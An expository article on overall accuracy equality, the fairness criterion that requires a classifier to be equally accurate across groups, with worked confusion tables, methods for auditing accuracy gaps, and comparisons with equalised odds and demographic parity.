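# Overall accuracy equality: equal accuracy across groups for classifiers and for learning algorithms that retrain

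## What equal accuracy across groups means

Overall accuracy equality is a fairness criterion for classifiers, which are programs that sort people or cases into categories. A classifier meets it when its predictions are correct equally often in every group. If 85 percent of a bank's predictions about women are correct, then 85 percent of its predictions about men must be too. Verma and Rubin (2018), in *Fairness Definitions Explained*, reported that researchers had proposed more than twenty notions of fairness for algorithms within a few years. Most of those in their catalogue compare simple proportions between groups, and the usual examples come from lending, hiring, college admission, medicine and decisions about bail or parole.

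### Classifiers, labels and groups

A classifier uses what is known about a case to guess something unknown. For a loan, the inputs might be the applicant's income and credit history, and the unknown is whether the applicant will repay. The guess is called the prediction, and the true value is called the label. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), also uses "label" for a classifier's output. In the formulas that follow, "label" always means the true value.

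Many classifiers first compute a score, often a probability, and then apply a threshold to turn it into a prediction. One applicant in the German loan records that Verma and Rubin used had an 88 percent score for good credit, so the classifier predicted "good". This counts as correct because her recorded label was also "good".

Accuracy measures only how often predictions match the recorded labels. In criminal justice the label is usually an arrest, which is not the same as an offence. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) point out in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* that police send more officers into the areas where some minorities live, which raises the number of arrests there. A classifier can match such arrest records very well and still predict poorly who commits crimes.

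A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic that has been a basis for discrimination in the past. *Classification* lists race, sex, religion, disability status and place of birth among the categories protected under United States law. An analyst can also define groups by a combination of characteristics, such as race and sex. The choice of groups matters because a classifier can be equally accurate for men and women, and for Black and white people, but less accurate for Black women.

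The classifier need not receive group membership as an input, but whoever tests it for equal accuracy needs that information. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, note that nobody can document unfairness towards a group whose members the data do not identify.

### The confusion table and the base rate

When there are only two categories, convention makes one of them "positive" and the other "negative". The words carry no praise or blame. For Verma and Rubin a positive is a good credit score, whereas for Berk and colleagues it is a failure on parole, since failure is what the risk assessment is there to predict. Each prediction then falls into one of four cells, and the grid of the four counts is a confusion table (or confusion matrix). Here is an invented one for a single group of 100 people:

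| | Predicted positive | Predicted negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label positive | 40 true positives | 10 false negatives | 50 |
| Label negative | 5 false positives | 45 true negatives | 50 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct, which is the number of true positives and true negatives divided by the total, here (40 + 45) / 100 = 0.85. The base rate is the share of the group whose label is positive, here 50 / 100 = 0.5. It describes the people, so it stays the same whatever the classifier predicts.

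Base rates often differ between groups. Berk and colleagues used records of 13,396 Black and 6,604 white defendants who had come before a magistrate after an arrest. Of these, 11 percent of the Black defendants and 6 percent of the white defendants were arrested for a violent crime within the next 21 months.

How common an outcome is directly affects accuracy. *Classification* gives the example of a classifier that always predicts no fatal traffic accident in the coming year. It is nearly always right because fatal accidents are rare, but it is worthless for assessing risk. Predicting "no violent arrest" for everyone in the arraignment data would be right for 89 percent of the Black defendants and 94 percent of the white defendants, a difference of five percentage points, even though the rule uses no information about them.

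### The definition and its origin

With P for probability and a vertical bar for "given", overall accuracy equality requires, for any two groups a and b:

P(prediction = label | group a) = P(prediction = label | group b)

With a separate confusion table for each group, the sum of true positives and true negatives, divided by the group's total, must be the same for every group. Suppose a second group has 200 members and the classifier is right about 170 of them. Its accuracy for that group is also 0.85, so the criterion holds, however those 170 divide into true positives and true negatives. The definition also applies to more than two groups or categories. With five groups, all five accuracies must match, and with three categories, one still counts the correct predictions.

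The name comes from Berk and colleagues, who listed the definition first among six kinds of fairness and credited it to an earlier paper of Berk's from 2016. They noted that it treats true negatives as being as desirable as true positives. Swapping the labels "positive" and "negative" throughout leaves every group's accuracy unchanged. In many settings, though, one kind of correct prediction matters more. A parole board may care twice as much about recognising the people who will succeed as about recognising those who will fail, and it then needs a version that weights the two kinds of correct prediction differently.

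They also remarked that the criterion was "not commonly used", because it does not distinguish accuracy for positives from accuracy for negatives. That was fair in 2018 but is less so now, since general tools for building classifiers have come to include the criterion. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) already named it among the constraints that its training method could impose, and the open-source library Fairlearn offers it ready-made. The reason they gave still holds, because an accuracy of 0.85 does not show how the other 0.15 divides between false positives and false negatives.

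Verma and Rubin used the same name in their catalogue of definitions and tested each definition on the same case. They trained a logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, on 1,000 German loan records. Since the records contained no single women, they compared married and divorced men with married and divorced women. The classifier's accuracy was 0.68 for the men and 0.71 for the women. Verma and Rubin called this three-point difference minor and judged that the classifier satisfied overall accuracy equality. They judged that it failed demographic parity, where the two figures were 0.81 and 0.75, a six-point difference. They gave no rule for how large a difference is acceptable.

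Verma and Rubin's catalogue misprints the formula as P(prediction = label, group = men) = P(prediction = label, group = women), with a comma where the bar should be. Read literally, this compares the share of the whole population that is male and correctly classified with the share that is female and correctly classified, so the result depends on how many men and women there are. For the two invented groups of 100 and 200 people, both with an accuracy of 0.85, the literal formula gives 85 / 300 = 0.28 and 170 / 300 = 0.57, and an equally accurate classifier fails. The worked figures of 0.68 and 0.71 show that Verma and Rubin meant the formula with the bar, the version that Makhlouf and colleagues print.

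### Other names for it, and names that mislead

"Accuracy parity" is the most common alternative name. *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* (2025), a study of models edited by adding and subtracting changes to their weights, uses this term for the definition above and reports negligible accuracy differences by gender and by race.

Fairlearn calls the criterion "error rate parity" and defines it as every group having the same probability of a wrong prediction as the population as a whole. This is equivalent to equal accuracy across groups, because error is one minus accuracy and groups that all match the overall error rate also match each other.

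Both names are also used for other criteria. In *Classification*, "error rate parity" means equalised odds, which requires the false negative rate and the false positive rate each to be equal across groups. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto use "accuracy parity" for predictive parity, which requires that people with a given prediction turn out to have a given label equally often across groups.

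A 2016 report by Dieterich and colleagues on a criminal risk score used the phrase "accuracy equity" to mean that the score had the same AUC (area under the curve) for Black and white defendants. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Berk and colleagues consider the idea related in spirit but formally different. They are right, because the AUC measures how well a score ranks people without using a particular threshold, while accuracy depends on the threshold. Because the terms overlap so much, readers need to see the formula to know what a claim that a system "has accuracy parity" means.

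### Four neighbouring criteria

The same confusion table supplies most of the other criteria that turn up in fairness tests.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the classifier to predict "positive" for the same share of every group. In the invented table, that share is 45 / 100.

P(prediction = positive | group a) = P(prediction = positive | group b)

Equalised odds requires both the true positive rate and the false positive rate to match across groups. The true positive rate is the share of positive labels that get a positive prediction (40 / 50 in the table), and the false positive rate is the share of negative labels that get one (5 / 50). The formula must therefore hold for both y = positive and y = negative.

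P(prediction = positive | label = y, group a) = P(prediction = positive | label = y, group b)

Predictive parity requires the share of predictions that are correct to be the same in every group, separately for positive and negative predictions. In the table, these shares are 40 / 45 for positive predictions and 45 / 55 for negative ones. Berk and colleagues call this requirement conditional use accuracy equality. Some writers, including Verma and Rubin, use "predictive parity" only for the requirement on positive predictions.

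P(label = y | prediction = y, group a) = P(label = y | prediction = y, group b)

Calibration is a property of scores rather than final predictions, so a confusion table doesn't contain enough information to check it. A score is calibrated by group if, in every group, a fraction r of the members who receive the score r are actually positive. For example, among people with a score of 0.7, 70% of the women and 70% of the men should be positive.

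P(label = positive | score = r, group a) = r, for every score r and every group a

### One classifier, a learning algorithm, a service that retrains

All these formulas describe one fixed classifier. They apply directly to a finished diagnostic program that a hospital buys and never changes. But people often want to call a learning algorithm fair, and its classifier can change each time it retrains.

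Equal accuracy may also be a property of the learning algorithm, the procedure that takes in labeled examples and returns a classifier. Saig and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, treat this procedure as random because running it on a new sample from the same population may produce a different classifier. Random choices during training, such as a neural network's starting values, have the same effect even when the data do not change. A developer who publishes a training recipe for others to use is offering a learning algorithm, and so is a company that promises each client a model fitted to the client's own data.

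A service may also retrain repeatedly on its current users, as a recommendation system might. Saig and Rosenfeld study what happens when people tend to stay with such a service if it predicts well for their group and leave if it does not. The mix of users changes, and the next classifier learns from the new mix. Its accuracy for each group then changes, which again affects who stays.

A learning algorithm has no single accuracy for a group, because each training run can return a classifier with a different accuracy. A definition of equal accuracy for learning algorithms therefore has to cover all the classifiers the algorithm might return. Saig and Rosenfeld do this by requiring accuracy to be equal across groups on average. A service that retrains replaces its classifier and may also change its own user population, so a test of this month's classifier on this month's users doesn't show whether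 accuracy will be equal next month.

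## Measuring the accuracy gap of one classifier

The accuracy gap of a fixed classifier is its accuracy in one group minus its accuracy in another. The harder parts of measuring it are making the choices that come first, such as which groups to compare and how large a gap is acceptable, and estimating how far off the result might be. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, set out a protocol for auditing insurance prices in which the auditor makes all of these choices before looking at the data. An auditor who makes them afterwards can unintentionally pick the ones that give the hoped-for answer.

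### Groups, threshold and test data

The auditor begins by writing down who belongs to which group and how anyone knows. Where nobody recorded race or sex, auditors often infer it from names or addresses. According to *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024), such inferences can be much less accurate for the smallest groups, and the resulting error in a measured disparity can be substantial. Suppose a classifier is right for 90 percent of group A and 80 percent of group B, but a fifth of the people whom the auditor has put in B really belong to A. The measured accuracy for B is then 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.82, and a gap of ten points looks like eight. (This assumes that the misplaced people are typical of group A. If the classifier does unusually badly on them, the gap may look too large instead.)

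The way a dataset defines its groups also needs checking. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) audited classifiers on four public datasets. One of these, a set of mortgage applications, records sex as male, female or "Joint", meaning that the applicant and co-applicant differ in sex. A language model failed the equalised odds test by sex because of a gap between joint and female applications. The gap between male and female applicants alone was 0.028, well inside the tolerance of 0.05.

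If the classifier applies a threshold to a score, the auditor should test it at the deployed system's threshold and freeze that threshold before scoring anyone in the test set. Otherwise the auditor can try several thresholds and report the smallest gap, which will probably be larger on new people. Zhang and Chu used 0.5 for their two census tasks. For hospital readmissions, they used the score that cut off the top 10 percent of the training data.

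The test data must come from people whom the classifier did not train on and who resemble the people it will be used on. If some people have several records, the data must be split by person rather than by record. In the readmission data, 3,266 of the 13,998 test patients had more than one hospital stay, so Zhang and Chu split the data by patient. Repeated stays also carry less information than the same number of stays by different people, and a standard error that ignores this is usually too small. If the data come from a survey, applying the survey's weights can also change the results. On the census tasks, it changed 4 of the 96 baseline verdicts.

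### The gap and its margin of error

Suppose the classifier is right for 90 percent of the 5,000 test subjects in one group and for 87 percent of the 400 in another. The gap is 0.03. Another test sample would have given a somewhat different figure, and the standard error (SE) measures how much such figures vary. For two separate groups with accuracies p₁ and p₂ and sizes n₁ and n₂, it is

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

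The standard error of the gap is √(0.90 × 0.10/5,000 + 0.87 × 0.13/400) = √(0.000018 + 0.000283) = 0.0173. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the interval for the gap is 0.03 ± 0.034, or −0.004 to 0.064. It contains both zero and 0.06, so the test rules out neither equal accuracy nor a gap of six points.

The smaller group contributes 94 percent of the variance. Doubling the larger group to 10,000 people would reduce the margin only from 0.034 to 0.033, while increasing the smaller group from 400 to 1,600 would reduce it to 0.018. An auditor who can afford more labels should spend the money on the smaller group.

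The formula is unreliable for very small groups. If the classifier is right about all 20 members of a group, the formula gives that group's accuracy a standard error of zero, even though 20 members are too few to determine the accuracy exactly. The formula also accounts only for the chance selection of the test set, not for variation between training runs.

It is best to report the gap with its sign. Many papers report the absolute value instead, which cannot average out to zero even when the two groups are equally accurate. For two such groups of 5,000 and 400 people, sampling noise alone would make the absolute gap average a little over one percentage point.

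### Showing that a gap is small

A firm that finds no statistically significant gap can't conclude that its classifier is equally accurate for all groups, because its test may have included too few people to detect a gap. With 40 people in the smaller group instead of 400, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points, and a serious gap could go unnoticed. A firm that wanted to pass would therefore have a reason to test as few people as possible. Conversely, with a million people in each group and accuracies near 0.90, a gap of a tenth of a percentage point is statistically significant, though hardly anyone would care about it.

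Huang and Hooker therefore recommend an equivalence test, a method that drug regulation has used to show that two products have practically the same effect. The auditor states a tolerance δ in advance, and the test starts from the assumption that the gap is at least that large:

H₀: |gap| ≥ δ, against H₁: |gap| < δ

The classifier passes only if the data justify rejecting H₀. To check this, the auditor computes a 90 percent interval, rather than a 95 percent one, because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, each at the 5 percent level. The classifier passes if the whole interval lies between −δ and +δ, and fails if the whole interval lies outside that range. If the interval is partly inside and partly outside, the result is "insufficient information", which Huang and Hooker do not count as a pass.

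In the running example, the 90 percent interval goes from 0.001 to 0.059. With a tolerance of 0.05, the verdict is "insufficient information". About 900 people in the smaller group would be just enough for a pass if the measured accuracies stayed exactly the same, but they will change as people are added. Under Huang and Hooker's power formula, that group would need about 2,400 people for an 80 percent chance of passing when the true gap is 0.03. With a tolerance of 0.06, the classifier already passes. The interval excludes zero, so there probably is a gap, but it is small enough to fall within that tolerance.

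An auditor can't derive the tolerance from statistics. Huang and Hooker take theirs from regulation, such as a 5 percent price difference in draft rules from Colorado. Zhang and Chu use 0.05 and say that it is a diagnostic criterion, not a fairness standard. Neither figure was meant for accuracy. An auditor can argue for a number before seeing the gap, based on the harm that an extra error does. Verma and Rubin instead called their three-point gap minor after seeing it.

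The burden of proof can also fall on whoever alleges a violation. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, assume that the gap is within the tolerance and certify a violation only on strong evidence that it is not. This suits a regulator who is about to impose a penalty. For early warning, they offer tests that miss fewer violations but raise more false alarms. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) extends the same assumption to gaps in either direction. In the running example, with a tolerance of 0.05, the firm cannot show that it complies, and the regulator cannot show that it doesn't. The same data can be reported as "no violation found" or "passed" depending on the test, but only an equivalence test gives positive evidence that the gap is small.

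### The Adult income data

The much-used Adult dataset holds records from the 1994 United States census, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on 80 percent of 32,561 records and tested it on the rest. They left sex out of the inputs. At a threshold of 0.5, the error rates for men and women differed by 0.085 ± 0.069, with women getting the more accurate predictions. The interval excludes zero but runs from 0.016 to 0.154, so the size of the gap is uncertain. They suggest that men's incomes may be harder to predict from the available data.

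The interval runs from 0.016 to 0.154. It excludes zero, so there is a gap, but with a tolerance of 0.05 the verdict would still be "insufficient information" because the interval includes values both below and above 0.05.

The interval is oddly wide, though. Chen and colleagues give the standard error formula above in their appendix, but for a test set of this size it yields a margin of only about 0.016, and they do not explain the difference. With that margin, the interval would run from 0.069 to 0.101 and the classifier would clearly fail. The estimated gap also seems inconsistent with their other figures. Their false negative and false positive rates, combined with base rates of about 30 percent for men and 10 percent for women, imply error rates of roughly 0.19 and 0.07, a gap nearer 0.12. It seems safe to conclude that the classifier was less accurate for men, but anyone who needs the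 size of the gap should recompute it, which is easy because the data are public.

### Difference or ratio

If a classifier is 99 percent accurate for one group and 98 percent accurate for another, the accuracies differ by 0.01 and their ratio is 0.99. But the error rates are 1 and 2 percent, so members of the second group get wrong predictions twice as often. Accuracies of 60 and 59 percent also differ by 0.01, but the error rates are 40 and 41 percent, which almost nobody would call a disparity. The difference is the number of extra people per hundred who get a wrong prediction, while the ratio of error rates is how many times as likely a wrong prediction is in one group as in the other. For a very accurate classifier, these two measures can leave opposite impressions, so a report should give both accuracies so that readers can calculate either measure.

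Ratios of accuracies, unlike ratios of error rates, are close to useless. A common rule of thumb in American employment law treats a selection rate below 80 percent of the highest group's as a sign of adverse impact. If the same threshold were applied to accuracy, a classifier that was right for 95 percent of one group and 77 percent of another would pass, although the second group's error rate is more than four times the first's.

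Error ratios need intervals too, and these tend to be wide because errors are rare. In the running example, the error rates are 0.13 and 0.10, a ratio of 1.3. The usual large-sample interval, computed on the logarithm of the ratio, runs from about 1.0 to 1.7. Huang and Hooker require a firm to pass on both the difference and the ratio. Requiring both seems sensible for accuracy as well, provided the ratio is of error rates.

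### The largest gap among many groups

A classifier has one accuracy gap for each pair of groups, so two groups give one gap and forty give 780. Auditors usually want a single number, and a popular one is the highest group accuracy minus the lowest, which Fairlearn can report.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the gap between the highest and lowest measured group accuracies is, on average, larger than the true gap. Suppose a classifier has a true accuracy of 0.80 in each of 100 groups of 50 people. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 0.057, so by chance some will be well above 0.80 and others well below. The highest and lowest will typically be about 28 percentage points apart, even though the true gap is zero.

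Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people split evenly into 5 to 150 groups, repeating each setting a thousand times. They tested six summary measures of disparity, including the largest difference, the largest ratio and the variance across groups. All six overstated the true disparity, and the error grew as the groups became smaller and more numerous. An auditor who compares a classifier across 15 age bands and 40 languages may therefore conclude that the disparity is larger across languages only because there are more of them.

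The variance can be corrected exactly by subtracting the average squared standard error, because the expected variance of the measured accuracies equals the true variance plus that average. In the example of 100 equal groups, the expected measured variance and the average squared standard error are both 0.0032, so subtracting leaves zero, which is the true variance.

Bootstrapping the corrected figure directly gives badly wrong confidence intervals. The bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples from the test data and recomputes the statistic. Each draw adds sampling noise to data that already contain some, so the correction subtracts too little. In the simulations with truly equal groups, none of the nominal 95 percent bootstrap intervals contained the true value of zero. When Lum and colleagues subtracted both layers of noise, the intervals contained zero between 93.0 and 99.7 percent of the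 time. On the Adult data, their uncorrected intervals showed differences in true positive rates across race and age groups, while the doubly corrected ones included zero.

A significance test has the same weakness if the auditor finds the worst pair and then tests that pair on the same data. The auditor can correct for the number of pairs. Another common remedy is to set a minimum group size, as Zhang and Chu did by requiring 100 test records. A minimum makes the statistics more reliable but leaves out the people we know least about. An audit that drops small groups should at least list them, so that readers don't assume those groups passed.

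### People whose outcome nobody sees

In lending, hiring and bail, the test data often lack labels for some people, though we have assumed so far that everyone has one. A bank learns whether the people it accepted repaid their loans, but not whether the people it rejected would have. Statisticians call labels selective when the decision determines whether they are observed.

One shortcut is to measure accuracy among accepted people only. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that a zero gap among the accepted does not imply a zero gap overall. Suppose 90 percent of the applicants a bank accepts repay in both groups, so accuracy among the accepted is 0.90 in each. In group 1 the bank rejects 60 percent of applicants, and 40 percent of those rejected would have repaid. In group 0 it rejects 30 percent, and 20 percent of those rejected would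 have repaid. Accuracy over all applicants is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72 in group 1 and 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.87 in group 0.

The alternative is to fill in the missing labels with a second model's guesses, which is called imputation. The gap that the auditor then observes is

observed gap = true gap − (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀)

The gap is group 1's accuracy minus group 0's. The rejection rate r is the share of a group that the bank rejects. Labels are 1 for "would repay" and 0 for "would not". The imputation error ε is the average of the guessed label minus the true label among a group's rejected members. It is positive when the second model overestimates how many of them would repay. Mistakes in opposite directions cancel, so a poor model can still have an ε of zero.

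The sign is minus because rejecting someone is correct if that person would not have repaid. A model that overestimates repayment among rejected people therefore makes correct rejections look like mistakes, which lowers the group's measured accuracy by rε.

Suppose the rejection rates are 60 percent for group 1 and 30 percent for group 0, and the second model is equally optimistic about both groups, with ε = 0.10. The bias term is then 0.60 × 0.10 − 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03. If the bank's decisions are actually 80 percent accurate for both groups, the audit will show 74 percent for group 1 and 77 percent for group 0, a gap of −0.03 when the true gap is zero. If they are actually three points more accurate for group 1, the audit will show equal accuracy. An imputation model that is equally optimistic about both groups therefore still distorts the gap whenever the rejection rates differ, and a larger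 test set does not remove the distortion.

Valdrighi and colleagues show that the true gap stays within a tolerance if the observed gap and the bias term are each no more than half of it. With a tolerance of 0.05, the limit for each is 0.025, so the bias of 0.03 is already too large. ε is hard to estimate because it concerns the people whose outcomes are missing. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate it from accepted people, giving more weight to those who resemble the rejected. This works only if everyone the bank might reject has had some chance of acceptance, and under a strict cutoff some people have none. A bank that wants to know its accuracy gap may therefore have to lend to a few applicants it would normally turn down.

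### One model under different numerical settings

Even with complete labels, a fixed classifier may not always make the same prediction for the same applicant. Computers round numbers, and how they round depends on the chip, the software and the number format. If an applicant's score is very close to the threshold, a difference in rounding can change the prediction.

Zhang and Chu measured how much this matters by varying only how the computer ran the model, while holding the trained model, test records, threshold and audit code constant. The tasks were income, employment, mortgage approval and hospital readmission. The models were three standard kinds for tabular data and two language models, with 4 billion and 24 billion parameters. They audited demographic parity and equalised odds, not accuracy gaps.

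Changing only the arithmetic had very little effect. Strict 32-bit arithmetic changed none of the smaller language model's 204,204 decisions compared with a 64-bit reference. TF32, a faster and coarser mode on Nvidia chips, changed 41 decisions on one chip and 39 on another. No pass or fail verdict changed in the planned tests. When Zhang and Chu later applied survey weights, one gap moved from 0.04999 to just over the 0.05 tolerance.

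Cheaper ways of running a model had larger effects. These also round the stored weights or use different software. The clearest case was the larger language model, which predicted employment for 20,000 people, with the audit comparing men and women:

| | Strict 32-bit | 8-bit serving | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share predicted positive | 0.447 | 0.544 | +0.097 |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.0567 | 0.0417 | −0.0150 (−0.0238 to −0.0064) |
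| Equalised odds gap | 0.0515 | 0.0394 | −0.0120 (−0.0267 to 0.0024) |

With a tolerance of 0.05, the model failed both tests in 32-bit form and passed both in 8-bit form. Zhang and Chu do not conclude that 8-bit serving is fairer, because the 8-bit model predicted "employed" for many more people, and when they held that number constant, the demographic parity gap rose to 0.0541 and failed again. Both 32-bit gaps were also so close to 0.05 that sampling error alone made their verdicts uncertain. The same was true of every pass or fail verdict in the study that changed at the thresholds fixed in advance. In the equivalence tests, however, one neural network lost its equivalence verdict under 8-bit arithmetic even though the 95 percent interval for its original gap, 0.032 to 0.046, was entirely within the tolerance. Retraining that kind of network from a new random start also changed 6 of 60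 verdicts.

A group's accuracy can change by no more than the share of its predictions that flip, and it changes less if some flips correct errors while others create them. TF32 flipped less than a tenth of a percent of the language models' decisions on every task, too few to matter for a large group. The 8-bit version of the larger model flipped 2,156 of the 20,000 employment predictions, or 11 percent, which could be enough to shift an accuracy gap by several percentage points. An accuracy audit should therefore test the model in the form people will use, and repeat the test on the same records whenever the hardware, software or number format changes. Zhang and Chu propose that the auditor declare the permitted configurations in advance, because a firm that chose its own could look for one under which it passes.

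## How equal accuracy differs from demographic parity and equalised odds

A classifier that is equally accurate for two groups can fail both demographic parity and equalised odds. A classifier that meets either of those can be much more accurate for one group than for the other. One identity accounts for most of this. Write b for a group's base rate, TPR for its true positive rate and TNR for its true negative rate, which is the share of negative labels that get a negative prediction (one minus the false positive rate). Then

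accuracy = b × TPR + (1 − b) × TNR

A group's accuracy is the average of its true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR), weighted by the base rate b and 1 − b respectively. For the invented group of 100 people with a base rate of 0.5, it is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.85. Equalised odds requires both rates to match across groups but does not constrain the weights, while equal accuracy requires only the weighted averages to match. Demographic parity requires the share of people predicted positive to match. That share is b × TPR + (1 − b) × (1 − TNR), which counts true and false positives alike.

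### Equalised odds with unequal accuracy

If equalised odds holds, two groups with base rates b₁ and b₂ share one TPR and one TNR. Subtracting one accuracy from the other gives

accuracy₁ − accuracy₂ = (b₁ − b₂) × (TPR − TNR)

Under equalised odds, the accuracy gap between two groups is zero only if their base rates match or the classifier is right equally often about positives and negatives. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) published this identity in terms of errors in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, where the absolute gap is the absolute difference in base rates times the absolute difference between the false positive rate and the false negative rate. They called it an open question whether equalised odds and equal accuracy could be guaranteed together.

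Berk and colleagues had already given an example of the two together in a set of invented parole tables, where a positive is a failure on parole. The men's first column below is the same as the women's, except that the counts for actual failures are doubled.

| | Women | Men | Men, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 300 | 600 | 800 |
| False negatives | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| False positives | 200 | 200 | 200 |
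| True negatives | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Base rate (share who fail) | 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| True positive rate | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| True negative rate | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.733 |
| Share predicted to fail | 0.50 | 0.533 | 0.667 |
| Predictions of failure that are wrong | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Predictions of success that are wrong | 0.40 | 0.571 | 0.40 |

In the first two columns all the rates are 0.60, so the weights make no difference and both groups get 60 percent accuracy. A parole board, however, sees only the predictions. When the algorithm predicts success, it is wrong 40 percent of the time for women and 57 percent of the time for men. Berk and colleagues remark that some people would call this unfair in the men's favour if a prediction of success makes release more likely. Equal accuracy and equalised odds both hold despite this difference. Predictive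 parity does not, but when base rates differ, an imperfect classifier cannot in general satisfy both predictive parity and equalised odds.

The third column shows Berk and colleagues' attempt at a remedy. Predictions of success are now wrong equally often for men and women, and the share of men predicted to fail equals the share who do fail. But accuracy is no longer equal, because the men's has risen to 0.733 while the women's is still 0.60. Equalised odds no longer holds either, because the algorithm now identifies 80 percent of the men who fail and only 60 percent of the women who fail. The change gives the men a better classifier, although Berk and colleagues present it as tuning the balance between the two kinds of error. Lowering a threshold to identify more failures would normally produce more false positives as well, whereas here 200 false negatives became true positives and nothing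 else changed.

Another pair of their tables has equalised odds without equal accuracy. The 900 women include 300 true positives, 200 false negatives, 200 false positives and 200 true negatives. For the 2,200 men, the counts are 600, 400, 600 and 600. Both groups have a true positive rate of 0.60 and a true negative rate of 0.50, but accuracy is 500 / 900 = 0.556 for women and 1,200 / 2,200 = 0.545 for men. The identity gives this gap as (0.556 − 0.455) × (0.60 − 0.50) = 0.010.

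The gap of one percentage point is small because both of its factors are small: the difference in base rates between the groups, and the difference between the true positive rate and the true negative rate. With base rates of 0.6 and 0.2, a true positive rate of 0.95 and a true negative rate of 0.60, the gap would be 14 points. A rule that predicts "no violent arrest" for everyone has a true positive rate of 0 and a true negative rate of 1 in both groups, so it meets equalised odds, but its accuracy gap equals the difference in base rates.

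Berk and colleagues also consider an algorithm that ignores all information and predicts failure for a random 30 percent of people. They apply it to 500 men, of whom 80 percent fail, and in a variation to 140 women, of whom 29 percent fail. Its true positive rate is 0.30 and its true negative rate 0.70 in both groups, so it satisfies both equalised odds and demographic parity. They use the example to show that predictive parity fails. Accuracy is also unequal, at 0.38 for the men and 0.59 for the women, a gap of 21 points. The algorithm is more accurate for the women because it predicts success for 70 percent of each group, and most of the women succeed while most of the men fail.

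These examples refute a proposition in the catalogue by Makhlouf and colleagues that a classifier with equalised odds always has equal accuracy. Anyone who relied on it could approve a classifier for meeting equalised odds and skip the accuracy test. The proposition also wrongly includes predictive parity. Accuracy is also an average of how often positive and negative predictions are correct, weighted by the share of predictions of each kind. Suppose positive predictions are right 90 percent of the time and negative ones 70 percent of the time in both groups. Accuracy is then 0.80 in a group where the classifier predicts half the members positive and 0.74 in a group where it predicts a fifth positive.

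Classifiers trained on real data can also come close to equalised odds while differing in accuracy between groups. Zhao and colleagues trained several neural networks on the Adult income records, in which the base rate is 0.310 for men and 0.113 for women. Three of their training methods kept departures from equalised odds small, but two of these left an accuracy gap of about 0.12. If equalised odds had held exactly, that gap would mean the false positive and false negative rates were about 0.6 apart. This is plausible because three quarters of the labels are negative, so a network that minimises total errors will favour negative predictions. The third method gave errors on positives and errors on negatives equal weight. At its strongest setting, it nearly eliminated the accuracy gap but made more errors in total.

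### When equalised odds holds only roughly

No real classifier meets equalised odds exactly, so an auditor may want to know how much accuracy gap a near miss allows. Zhao and colleagues prove that the gap is at most

(difference in base rates) × (false positive rate + false negative rate) + 2 × (equalised odds gap)

where the two error rates are for the whole population and the equalised odds gap is the larger of the groups' differences in true positive rate and false positive rate. The bound is correct but loose, and they say themselves that it may not be the tightest. For the 900 women and 2,200 men it allows a gap of 0.091, nine times the real one.

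A little algebra on the accuracy identity gives an exact version:

accuracy₁ − accuracy₂ = (b₁ − b₂)(TPR₂ − TNR₂) + b₁(TPR₁ − TPR₂) + (1 − b₁)(TNR₁ − TNR₂)

The first term is the part due to different base rates. The other two together are a weighted average of the differences that equalised odds requires to be zero, so their sum cannot exceed the equalised odds gap. An auditor can compute all three terms from each group's confusion table.

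With the retuned men as group 1 and the women as group 2, the first term is zero because the women's two rates are equal. The second is 0.667 × 0.20 = 0.133, and the third is zero, so the men's higher true positive rate accounts for the entire gap. With the women as group 1, the base rates account for 3.3 points and the true positive rates for 10. The total is the same, but the split depends on which group comes first, so a report that quotes the split should give both versions.

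### Equal accuracy with opposite errors

Equal accuracy is one equation in four rates, so many different combinations of those rates satisfy it. Here are two invented groups of 100 job applicants each. A positive label means the applicant is qualified, and a positive prediction leads to an offer.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, offered a job | 40 | 20 |
| Qualified, rejected | 20 | 0 |
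| Unqualified, offered a job | 0 | 20 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 40 | 60 |
| Base rate | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The classifier is right about 80 of the 100 people in each group. In group 1 all of its mistakes are false negatives, and it rejects a third of the qualified applicants. In group 2 all of its mistakes are false positives, so every qualified applicant gets an offer and so does a quarter of the unqualified ones. Equalised odds fails badly, with true positive rates of 0.67 and 1 and false positive rates of 0 and 0.25. Demographic parity holds because 40 people in each group get an offer. An audit that tested only equal accuracy and demographic parity would therefore pass this classifier, even though all of its mistakes either harm qualified applicants in group 1 or favour unqualified applicants in group 2.

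Makhlouf and colleagues give a smaller example of the same kind, with eight women and eight men. Seven of the women and two of the men are qualified. The classifier's only mistakes are rejecting three qualified women and hiring three unqualified men. It is therefore right about five people in each group, yet it hires four women and five men. Makhlouf and colleagues conclude that lumping the two kinds of error together is "very often misleading for fairness purposes", which is hard to dispute for a hiring decision.

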